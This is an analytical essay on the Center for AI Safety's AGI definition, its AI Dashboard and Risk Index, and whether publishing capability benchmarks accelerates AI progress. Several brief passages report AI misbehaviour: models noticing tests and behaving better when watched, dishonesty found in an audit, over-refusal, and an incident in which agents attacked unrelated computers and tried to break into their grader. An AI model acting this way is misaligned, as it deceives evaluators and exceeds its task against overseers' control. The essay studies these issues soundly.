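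*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) points out that the theory describes how abilities vary together but not why. It proposes that people have mechanisms that keep their abilities together, such as a shift toward relying on knowledge when stress weakens working memory. An AI system might have no such mechanisms.

### Ten domains, worth 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and weighted them equally in the "AGI score" to reward breadth. The table shows their results for two OpenAI models, with each domain scored out of ten.

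| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
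| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. In one reasoning question, a shopper named Mary takes a can of crisps to the till, and the model must say whether she is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. One working memory task is to put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order. To test memory retrieval, the grader asks about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the model should reply that he never fought there.

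These are examples, because the definition has no fixed set of questions. It describes the tasks an AI must be able to do, and anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers and lets graders replace a test that has become too easy. But two graders may disagree, and a model's score may fall because a grader chose a harder test. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people will publish different estimates.

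The scores are also coarse, so a difference of one or two points between models would mean little. Planning, for example, is worth one point, and a model earned either all of it or none.

### Where GPT-5 gained points, and the 58% figure

Hendrycks and colleagues first gave GPT-5's total as 58%, a figure that still appears in articles about the definition. The summary table in that version listed 5% for working memory, but the scores in the more detailed table added up to only 4%. The current version uses 4%, which lowers the total to 57% even though GPT-5 did no worse on the tests.

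At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4, as tested, could not do. Mathematics added six points and reasoning seven. GPT-5 missed a reasoning point on adaptation, which was tested with a card-sorting game in which the player works out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (made-up facts). According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often. A Claude model might therefore have earned some of those points in 2025.

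Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The tasks include repeating a shopping list from earlier in the day, summarising the end of a novel draft the user shared the day before, and applying a formatting rule the user explained earlier in the week. A language model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends, so the model does not learn from later conversations as a new employee would.

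### Whether notes and searches count as memory

Developers work around this gap with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". One is a long context window, which lets a model take in a large amount of text at once. A programmer can put an entire codebase into the window, and the model will respond as if it had learned the code. But the model has to process that text again in each new session, which takes a lot of computation, and the approach fails for work that builds up over weeks.

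Another workaround is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the results to the prompt. "A Definition of AGI" argues that this hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory of its own experiences. The paper suggests that a real solution might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters while the model is in use.

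The LessWrong essay *a bad definition of agi* questions why Hendrycks and colleagues count retrieval as a contortion but not chain of thought, in which, it argues, a model uses its skill at writing to make up for weak logic. They tested GPT-5 in a mode that sometimes reasons this way. One possible answer is that the model produces its own reasoning, whereas a database supplies facts from outside, but this doesn't cover a model that writes its own notes and reads them the next day.

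To decide whether a memory aid legitimately extends a system's ability, Reynolds proposes measuring performance with the aid, with a damaged version of it, and without it. In his invented example, one system's score drops from 80% to 45% and then 20%, while another's drops from 80% to 70% and then 65%. He would count the aid as a legitimate extension only for the second system.

He also proposes teaching a model something new and testing it in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. If it scores 80% straight after the lesson and then 60%, 40% and 20%, its average retention is (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 50%. This would give more information than a single test. However, the model still can't use notes or other tools, so the results measure what it can remember unaided, not how well it would do in a job that allows notes.

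### When 90% could also be 0%

If an AI scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, the arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 90%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it 0%.

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss almost the same case, warning that a system with an AGI score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They compare intelligence to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest part. This comparison counts against their own formula, because in an arithmetic mean ten extra points in a strong domain fully make up for ten missing points in a weak one.

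Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of averages that penalise uneven profiles to different degrees:

Score = (average over the domains of (domain score)ᵖ)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and becomes the even stricter harmonic mean when p is −1. For two domains with scores of 90% and 10%, these averages are 50%, 30% and 18%. Fourati prefers to average the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, and calls this measure the area under the curve.

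The next table applies several methods to the first version's scores, which put GPT-5 at 58%. The second row weights each ability by how closely it is related to *g* in people and how much other abilities depend on it. Reynolds suggested these unequal weights as an illustration. The last three rows are Fourati's results.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 27% | 58% |
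| Arithmetic mean, Reynolds's weights | 30% | 65% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 7% | 24% |

Changing the weights matters much less than changing the type of average. Reynolds argues that a system unable to retain anything is missing something essential to intelligence, yet his weights reduce memory storage from 10% of the total to 7%, which raises GPT-5's score.

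GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because one of its domain scores is zero. It is 16% because Fourati replaced zeros with a millionth of full marks. If he had used 1%, the geometric mean would have been 39% and the area under the curve about 36%. The precise figures therefore depend on an arbitrary choice about how to treat a score of zero.

These averages are also very sensitive to the weakest domain. Fourati considers a future model that matches GPT-5 except for a score of 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise three points to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%, which seems too large an increase for adding a modest memory.

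Fourati cites GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, as support for his measure. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a score on a set of hard puzzles isn't on the same scale as a percentage of human abilities. His stronger argument is that a single total hides gaps, but publishing all ten scores shows those gaps without a new formula.

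### Do human factors exist in machines?

CHC theory is based on differences between people. A vocabulary test is a good indicator of a person's wider verbal ability partly because people learn words in similar ways. A language model trained on much of the web may know every word in the test and still lack abilities that usually accompany a large vocabulary in people. GPT-5, for example, earned full marks in mathematics but could not remember anything from the previous day, a combination found in few people.

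Studies of AI models give the theory partial support. Ren and colleagues found that a single component, resembling a general factor, explained more than 70% of the variation between models on their capability tests. But the results do not clearly match the theory's broad abilities. Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's format can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does, which CHC theory gives no reason to expect.

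Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they don't need machines to have the same factors. They test narrow abilities directly to see whether an AI can do what an educated adult can do. This is a good defence of the list of tasks, but it leaves less reason to sort them into exactly ten domains of equal weight. Reynolds, for example, treats memory storage and retrieval as two parts of one broad ability. Merging them would leave nine domains and raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

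*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades several definitions of AGI, reaches a similar verdict. It credits this definition with taking its domains from a theory that the definition's proposers can't rewrite to suit themselves, but points out that they still had to choose how to adapt human tests, weight the domains, treat memory aids and combine the scores. The theory is not completely independent of them either, because Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote the paper proposing the definition, is one of the psychologists whose work on CHC theory it cites.

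The LessWrong essay raises a different problem, which is that a system could be generally intelligent and still fail the tests. It borrows an example from the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which wolf-like animals are intelligent only as a pack. An AI made of several simple parts might be similar, and a tester who switched off one part would no longer be testing the whole system. The essay is right that a low score can't prove a system lacks general intelligence. A very high score would be more informative, because it would show that the system can do nearly everything on a long and varied list.

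The standard for 100% is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered every part of the test, not just someone with a college degree. The test includes keeping a beat, describing the role of Iran's Guardian Council and solving a calculus problem, and many graduates can't do all three.

### What the score leaves out

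The definition excludes physical skills such as movement and touch, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind and not the body. It also excludes economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical tasks, better and more cheaply than people.

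Excluding economic value makes the definition clearer, but a model's score can then change independently of its usefulness. A developer could gain a point by teaching a model to draw circles quickly with a mouse, and that point counts as much as the one for planning. A model can also become far more useful without its score rising. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so the famous problems that AI solved in 2026 could not have raised its successors' mathematics scores.

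A low score also doesn't mean a model is safe. The paper lists kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic pathogen or carry out AI research without human help. A model could do either without some of the abilities that count toward the score, such as a sense of rhythm.

### Forecasts, and judgements of 2026 models

Khoja and Hiscott estimated how hard it would be to close the gap in each domain where GPT-5 lost points. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of these gaps, including the one in vision. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for example, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. They also thought that many apparent failures of reasoning were failures to perceive the images correctly, since leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given the puzzles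 as text.

Memory storage was the exception, because they thought it needed a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

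Checking it will require up-to-date scores, which are missing. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website. A person has to run many separate tests to grade a model, which may be why the list has not grown. Without new results, the definition serves its main purpose less well, because people arguing about whether AGI has arrived can't refer to a current score.

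They have used other standards instead. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research and consulting firm Forrester concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra qualified as AGI, though it barely met two of the firm's three criteria.

Part of Forrester's evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out how to play unfamiliar games. Earlier leading models had scored about 1%. Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which improved the model's memory. Whether Astra solved the test depends on whether such software is considered part of the system or a contortion.

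The business professor Ethan Mollick was slightly more cautious about a later model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, and judged the model "almost" there. This standard demands more skill than CAIS's because it compares AI with experts, but less breadth because it covers only most tasks and only those done on a computer. A model with no lasting memory could meet Mollick's standard but could score at most 90% on CAIS's.

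Given one prompt, Fable 5.2 worked out how to control a small keyboard with light-up keys and wrote six games for it. It also rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, a job Mollick thought would have taken people months. But the first version of the course was accurate and dull, and the second was a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

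Mollick wrote that the remaining weaknesses were harder to describe than the earlier simple errors and hallucinations. The ten domains include tests of clear writing and of inventing many uses for a pencil, but a model could pass both and still fail to detect that its work is boring.

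## 2025 and 2026: the public dashboard and the people who use the scores

In December 2025 CAIS put many of its measures on one public website, the AI Dashboard, which ranks leading models on three leaderboards for text, vision and risk. CAIS announced it in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* and said it runs the tests itself so that all the models are tested on the same tasks.

The dashboard also tracks three milestones for the industry as a whole. CAIS uses its own definition of AGI to measure progress towards it, and the Remote Labor Index to measure progress towards automating remote work. For self-driving cars, it uses a community project's records of disengagements, which occur when Tesla's Full Self-Driving software hands control back to the driver or the driver takes over. Those records cover only Teslas, and the drivers who log their trips may not be typical.

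### How the averages work

The text index averages five tests, which cover coding, systems administration, expert reasoning, abstract reasoning and text adventure games. The vision index averages another five, which cover embodied reasoning (working out how to act in a physical space), navigation, mental visualisation, intuitive physics and puzzles.

The Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

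| Test | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | The model gives useful answers to biology questions that could also help someone do harm |
| Agent Red Teaming | Attackers can often get round the model's safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | The model is much more confident than it should be |
| MASK | The model often gives deliberately false answers under pressure |
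| MACHIAVELLI | The model deceives and exploits others in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | The model takes intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

A model that scores 10, 20, 60, 40, 50 and 20 on these tests has a Risk Index of 200/6 = 33.3. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score at launch, 33.6, and CAIS called it the safest frontier model.

A second model that scored 0 on five tests and 100 on the virology questions would have a Risk Index of 16.7. It would rank as far safer than the first, although it would help with every dangerous biology question. Anyone worried about one particular danger therefore needs the separate scores. The security company Gray Swan reports separate scores in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks of its own. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, it lists 5.7% for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, 6.2% for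 biological weapons and 8.0% for cheating on ordinary tasks.

The order of models on the Risk Index depends mostly on the tests where their scores differ most. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that MACHIAVELLI scores barely differed between models. If that is still true, MACHIAVELLI has little effect on which model ranks first, even though it makes up a sixth of the index.

One component of the Risk Index, calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, can also fall without any safety work, simply because models get more answers right. It was 89 for GPT-4o and 39 for the leading model in late 2026. If CAIS uses the calibration error directly, a fall of that size takes 50/6, or about 8 points, off the index. Ren and colleagues warned about this problem in *Safetywashing*, though here it affects only one test in six.

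A model could also score well by refusing too much, because none of the six tests, as CAIS describes them, penalises a model for turning down a harmless request. Artificial Analysis tries to correct for this with a rival safety index, launched on 1 December 2026. The index, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks.

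The launch ranking also calls for caution because Anthropic's own audit of Opus 4.5 found that the model had some tendency to be dishonest and to notice when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer on the dashboard than it is in use.

Still, the Risk Index seems to measure something besides general capability. At launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on both capability leaderboards and Opus 4.5 averaged second place, so the two were close in ability. But Opus 4.5 came first on the Risk Index, while Gemini 3 Pro came ninth.

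### Replacing a test that has worn out

Opus 4.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.2 points on the dashboard's original coding test, SWE-Bench Verified. That test has 500 tasks in which an AI agent fixes faults in real software, so the gap was one task. As scores approached the maximum, the Center for AI Safety replaced SWE-Bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. The new test has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, whereas the old one used only Python, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

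Such a change makes an average hard to follow over time. Consider two invented models on a five-part index.

| | Coding | Other four tests | Average of five | Average without coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60, 40, 50, 30 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| Model B | 60 | 62, 42, 52, 32 | 49.6 | 47.0 |

If the index's makers replace the coding test with a harder one and model A scores 50 on it, model A's average drops from 52 to 46 although the model hasn't changed. If they drop coding altogether, each remaining test counts for a quarter of the index instead of a fifth, and model B overtakes model A. A chart that joined the old averages to the new ones would show a false decline or hide a real improvement.

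The remedy is to run older models on the new test and recalculate their averages. CAIS did at least part of this, since its chart of progress on SWE-Bench Pro goes back to GPT-4o. But rerunning old models costs money, and developers eventually withdraw them. A cheaper safeguard is to number each version of an index, as Artificial Analysis does. For version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, it upgraded one test and added another with private questions. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on that version, and readers can tell from the version number not to compare this score with one from an earlier version.

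### Why CAIS's scores differ from the companies' own

CAIS tests every model on SWE-Bench Pro with the same simple scaffold, Terminus-2, which lets the model type commands but gives it no special tools. To check this setup, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent, and compared all the results with the developers' published scores.

| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex CLI | Developer's figure |
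|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | Not tested | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | Not tested | 51.6% |

Which company is ahead depends on the scaffold. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in CAIS's setup but trails it by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures. Chance is unlikely to explain a reversal that large, because the standard error of each score is under 2 points.

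Using the same scaffold for every model is not necessarily fair. OpenAI's models did consistently better in Codex CLI, by 4 points for GPT-5.4 and by 25 for the older GPT-5, perhaps because OpenAI had trained them to use similar tools. CAIS's figures are a good measure of how models perform with the same basic tools, but a software company choosing a product would learn more from testing each model in the agent the company will use.

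### Companies, trackers and the press

The individual tests have a wider audience than the dashboard. Google led with MMLU when it announced Gemini in December 2023, and Anthropic cited the Remote Labor Index for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Such announcements show that a company expects the score to impress customers, but not that the test changed how the company trained or released the model.

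Organisations that track AI progress use the tests too. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), part of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 30 percentage points in a year. Concordia AI, which monitors the risks of leading models, includes MASK and WMDP among its tests. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk score Concordia AI had recorded rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks and 38% for biology. Concordia AI and CAIS both call their measure a "Risk Index", but the two indexes combine different tests, so their numbers are not comparable.

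The clearest outside use of the dashboard itself is in company report cards from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies in six domains. The dashboard's safety tests were one of nine indicators in the "Current Harms" domain. The others included two Stanford benchmarks, the companies' handling of safety incidents and their military work.

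CAIS's scores probably had little effect on the final grades. The overall grade was the average of six domain grades, and CAIS's tests were one of nine indicators in one domain. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, but with equal weights the tests would have made up about 2% of a company's overall grade. The Future of Life Institute also described benchmark results as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture", because they miss harms such as psychosis and self-harm associated with chatbots.

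eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* then reported the grades, with Anthropic first at 2.66, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. The dashboard's results were a small part of this ranking, which another organization produced. CAIS's own tests have received more direct coverage. For example, TIME reported the virology results in 2025, and The Decoder reported Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index in 2026.

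CAIS also cites the scores as evidence of how fast AI is progressing. In July 2026, its *AISN #76* compared Fable 5's 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index with the best score in October 2025, which was 2.5%. It concluded that the capabilities of leading models had "more than quadrupled in eight months" and described the trend as exponential.

The score had risen more than sixfold, but this doesn't mean that capability had risen sixfold, and CAIS had also improved its testing setup in the meantime. The score couldn't keep growing exponentially, since another rise of the same proportion would have taken it past 100%. CAIS also called the projects representative of remote work across the economy, which is too strong given the kinds of work the index leaves out.

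Khoja had helped write the Center for AI Safety's definition, so Khoja's AGI forecast, which the center mentioned in *AISN #65*, is not evidence of outside interest in the definition either.

### Governments

In February 2026, CAIS's virology results reached governments through the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by over 100 experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report gives decision-makers evidence but makes no specific policy recommendations.

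BISI, a British think tank, states in its summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that OpenAI's o3 "outperforms 94% of domain experts" at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The model beat virologists on written questions, but a minister who read only the summary might think it had beaten them at solving problems in a laboratory.

In 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes went beyond citing HarmBench and used it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test would have changed a decision only if Anthropic had delayed or altered the model because of the result, or if the officials had asked it to. The most likely example of a changed decision still comes from a company, xAI, which added virology safeguards.

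### Capability scores get more attention than risk scores

There are no good public data on how many people consult each of the dashboard's leaderboards, or how often journalists and officials cite them. The best evidence on capability and risk tests in general comes from Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index. The chapter records which public benchmarks developers had reported for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

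They looked for developers' results on nine capability tests, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, and nine tests of safety and responsibility, including HarmBench and WMDP. With seven models, each group had 63 possible results. Developers had reported 36 (57%) for capability and 5 (8%) for safety, and three of those five were for Opus 4.5.

The contrast is large, but it understates how much the companies test for safety. As Stanford HAI acknowledges, they also run internal tests and hire people to attack their models, but they rarely publish the results in a form outsiders can compare. The choice of benchmarks also affects the contrast. The capability list is mostly tests developers already treat as standard, while the safety list includes less familiar ones such as MakeMePay, which tests whether a model can talk someone into paying it.

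Independent testers had the same preference. Stanford HAI found that the vast majority of evaluations by Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and the ranking site Arena concerned reasoning, coding, mathematics or images. One reason is that some safety properties are hard to score across different uses. A measure of fairness that suits hiring, for example, may not suit medicine. This problem applies much less to refusals and jailbreaks, which Artificial Analysis covers in its new index. Yu and colleagues note that researchers have long used benchmarks and leaderboards to recognise technical achievement and encourage competition.

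Even CAIS does not always give capability and risk scores equal space. When it announced the dashboard, it reported both the capability and risk rankings of Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5. When it wrote about Fable 5 seven months later, it reported the model's Remote Labor Index score but not its Risk Index score.

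## Does publishing capability benchmarks speed up the race?

The attention that CAIS's capability scores attract is in tension with its rule against making AI safer by making it more capable. CAIS adopted the rule so that its work would improve safety "differentially", meaning more than it improves capability. In their 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika used "capabilities externality" to mean a speed-up of general AI progress caused by work done for another purpose, and urged safety researchers to keep such effects small. A year later, they and Woodside listed AI races among four sources of catastrophic risk. If Humanity's Last Exam or the Remote Labor Index speeds up the race, CAIS is adding to a danger that its own director has described.

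CAIS justifies these tests as sources of information. Phan and colleagues wrote that Humanity's Last Exam would give scientists and policymakers a common reference point. Mazeika and colleagues hoped the Remote Labor Index would give people evidence about automation in time to prepare for it, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted their definition of AGI to show how far today's AI is from human cognition. This justification fits MATH less well, because its makers released it with a large training set meant to help researchers raise their models' scores.

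### Four ways a published test could speed up AI

A benchmark can give researchers a target. To confirm that a target sped up AI progress, someone would have to show that researchers devised a method for the benchmark, that the method made models better in general, and that nobody else was about to find it. MATH meets the first two conditions fairly well, but the third is much harder to establish.

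In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, who then led the safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, doubted that such discoveries depend much on what anyone chooses to measure. His example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. Christiano thought it had spread slowly because few people could use GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well.

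A benchmark affects the race most directly when a good answer is itself useful for building AI. In KernelBench-Mega, which is not a CAIS test, models write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Import AI reported that Anthropic's Fable wrote one that ran 18.7 times as fast as an optimised baseline, compared with 14.4 times for Claude Opus 4.8. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to run, so a winning entry could itself speed up research, unlike a correct answer to a question about a hummingbird's tendons.

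The benchmark may also supply training data. The best test would be to train two copies of a model, one on the benchmark's problems and one on similar problems from elsewhere, and compare them on new questions. No such comparison has resolved this for MATH, but its documented use in training by OpenAI and DeepSeek is the best evidence for any of the four routes.

Public rankings might make companies hurry. Internal records could confirm this if they showed that a company had reassigned researchers or moved up a release to beat a rival's score. Companies rarely publish such records, and their announcements of high scores can't confirm that rankings made them hurry.

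In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says he believes a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A benchmark ranking makes a lead easier to see, though rivals can also judge one another's models by using them.

Knowing how advanced a rival is does not always make a company go faster. If a small lead will decide who wins, two companies that learn they are level both have a reason to cut corners. If several companies can succeed, one that doesn't know how advanced its rivals are may hurry more than one that does, because it fears being behind.

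Competition can also favour safety. Amodei says that people who join Anthropic tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. A prominent ranking of risk scores might have a similar effect.

A high score can also attract investors. Christiano thought most of the acceleration from sharing information would come this way, because people who had underestimated AI would put more money into it. An economist could look for this effect by checking whether funding rises after an unexpectedly high score. But companies often publish scores when they launch products. Anthropic published Fable 5.2's Remote Labor Index score when it launched the model, so an investor who bought shares in an AI company that week could have been reacting to the score or to the model itself.

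The same score can also alarm some readers and attract others, and CAIS can't publish it for only one group. In Import AI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treated the rise in Remote Labor Index scores as a sign that organisations with few or no people might take over parts of the economy, and asked what would happen to online employment if scores reached 80%. A freelancer would probably take such a score as a warning, but an investor could take it as an estimate of the market.

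### The case for publishing

Christiano defended publishing tests, results, descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. He had a stake in the answer because he had helped start the evaluation team whose work he was defending, but he explained his estimates clearly enough for others to check them.

He argued that developers learn the least from published scores, because they use the models every day and already have a good sense of what the models can do, while officials and the public learn more. He also thought that extra enthusiasm would add little to companies' efforts, because they were already pushing hard and would run short of chips and trained researchers. He thought a shared understanding of the facts would have more effect on policy.

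His least obvious argument was that some acceleration now would slow progress later. In 2023 few people were working on agents built from language models. Early investment would use up the easy improvements, leaving fewer for later, when more money arrived. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and that a day when AI was very powerful would be worth about twice as much for safety work as a day in 2023. Measured in 2023 days, the trade comes to:

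Net value = (days regained later × value of a later day) − 1

On his central guesses, this is (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does no harm overall. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the guesses.

| Days regained for each day of speed-up | If a later day is worth 2 | If a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −0.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

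Christiano thought any value from 0 to 0.9 was reasonable for agents. The last row covers the possibility that faster progress now leads to even faster progress later. He doubted this, partly because of what he had seen over the previous ten years.

The trade looks worse in 2026. Agents now attract enormous investment, so fewer easy improvements are left to use up. AI also does a growing share of AI research, which makes the last row of the table more plausible than it was. The later days, which are the more valuable ones, may also have already arrived.

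In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying models to learn about the dangers of advanced AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Christiano's overall case relies more on the benefits of publication. He thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could cut the risk by tens of percent, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information were five to ten times the harm from acceleration. At that ratio, if publication reduced the risk by 20%, acceleration would increase it by 2% to 4%. He gave no calculation for the ratio and said understanding was hard to measure.

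He described specific benefits, though. A company that underestimates its model may not protect it well enough against theft. It may also wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from the real world, and so trust its good behaviour too much. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, later added that many governments and companies plan to take precautions only when AI reaches certain capabilities, and that these plans depend on accurate tests.

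### Doubts among safety researchers

In 2023 Open Philanthropy was preparing to fund new benchmarks of AI agents. According to *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*, it wanted tests that would help researchers with very different starting views agree on whether extreme capabilities and risks were plausible in the near future. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the programme and now works at the evaluation group METR, expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought the benefits would outweigh this harm, but first asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether they agreed.

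Of the 30 people who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Support was less firm than these figures suggest, since 11 of the 30 said they felt torn at first. Cotra had also chosen the people herself and told them what she wanted to do, their answers were not anonymous, and she is married to Christiano. The survey is good evidence that few of the people she asked wanted to stop the programme, but weak evidence that continuing it was the right decision.

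Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, was one of those who had no idea. He worried that tests would miss the real problems and create a false sense of security. Even if the tests did reveal a dangerous capability, he saw no good plan for what to do next, and he preferred to work directly on limiting AI development.

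If nobody acts on a benchmark's warning, publishing it has a downside and almost no benefit. This challenges Christiano's argument more seriously than a higher estimate of the acceleration would. The Virology Capabilities Test is a partial answer, because xAI said it would consider safeguards after seeing the results. It is harder to name a precaution that anyone took because of Humanity's Last Exam.

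Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive but thought it depended on what the money paid for. A $5 million project to train leading models on many game environments seemed bad to him, while projects that cost less than $1 million were probably good. He also rejected Christiano's view that progress on agents tends to make AI safer. Christiano expected developers to combine steps that people could understand, but Habryka expected them to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make the agents harder to check.

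Habryka has been closer to the truth so far. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks became central to reasoning models. Christiano had also thought that agents might reach human-level usefulness before they seriously exploited flaws in how people score them. According to Amodei, in a 2026 incident at OpenAI, a swarm of agents attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to break into the system that was grading it. Christiano's case for sharing test results can still hold if agents are not a safe kind of AI, but it then depends more on the benefits to outsiders.

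### How the design of a test changes the risk

CAIS can reduce some of these risks when it designs a test. The table compares four benchmarks on the features that matter most for training.

| | MATH | Humanity's Last Exam | Virology Capabilities Test | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training split | 7,500 problems with worked solutions | None | None | None |
| Test items anyone can download | All 5,000 | 2,500 | None | 10 of 240 |
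| Who or what grades the answers | A program | An AI model | A program | Three people per project |

MATH carries by far the highest risk of speeding up the race, because it has a large training split and checking millions of answers automatically takes almost no compute.

Humanity's Last Exam comes second, because its public questions have answers that an AI judge can check. At first, the difficulty of the questions somewhat limited their use for training. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each question and makes eight attempts at each. It would get at least one correct answer on only about 34% of the questions, and DeepSeek's algorithm learns nothing from the rest. At a 50% chance, it would get both right and wrong answers on more than 99% of them. The real shares would be lower, because a model solves some questions nearly every time and others almost never. Still, the exam becomes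 better training material as models improve. The errors in its answer key make it worse material, since a model would sometimes be rewarded for a wrong answer.

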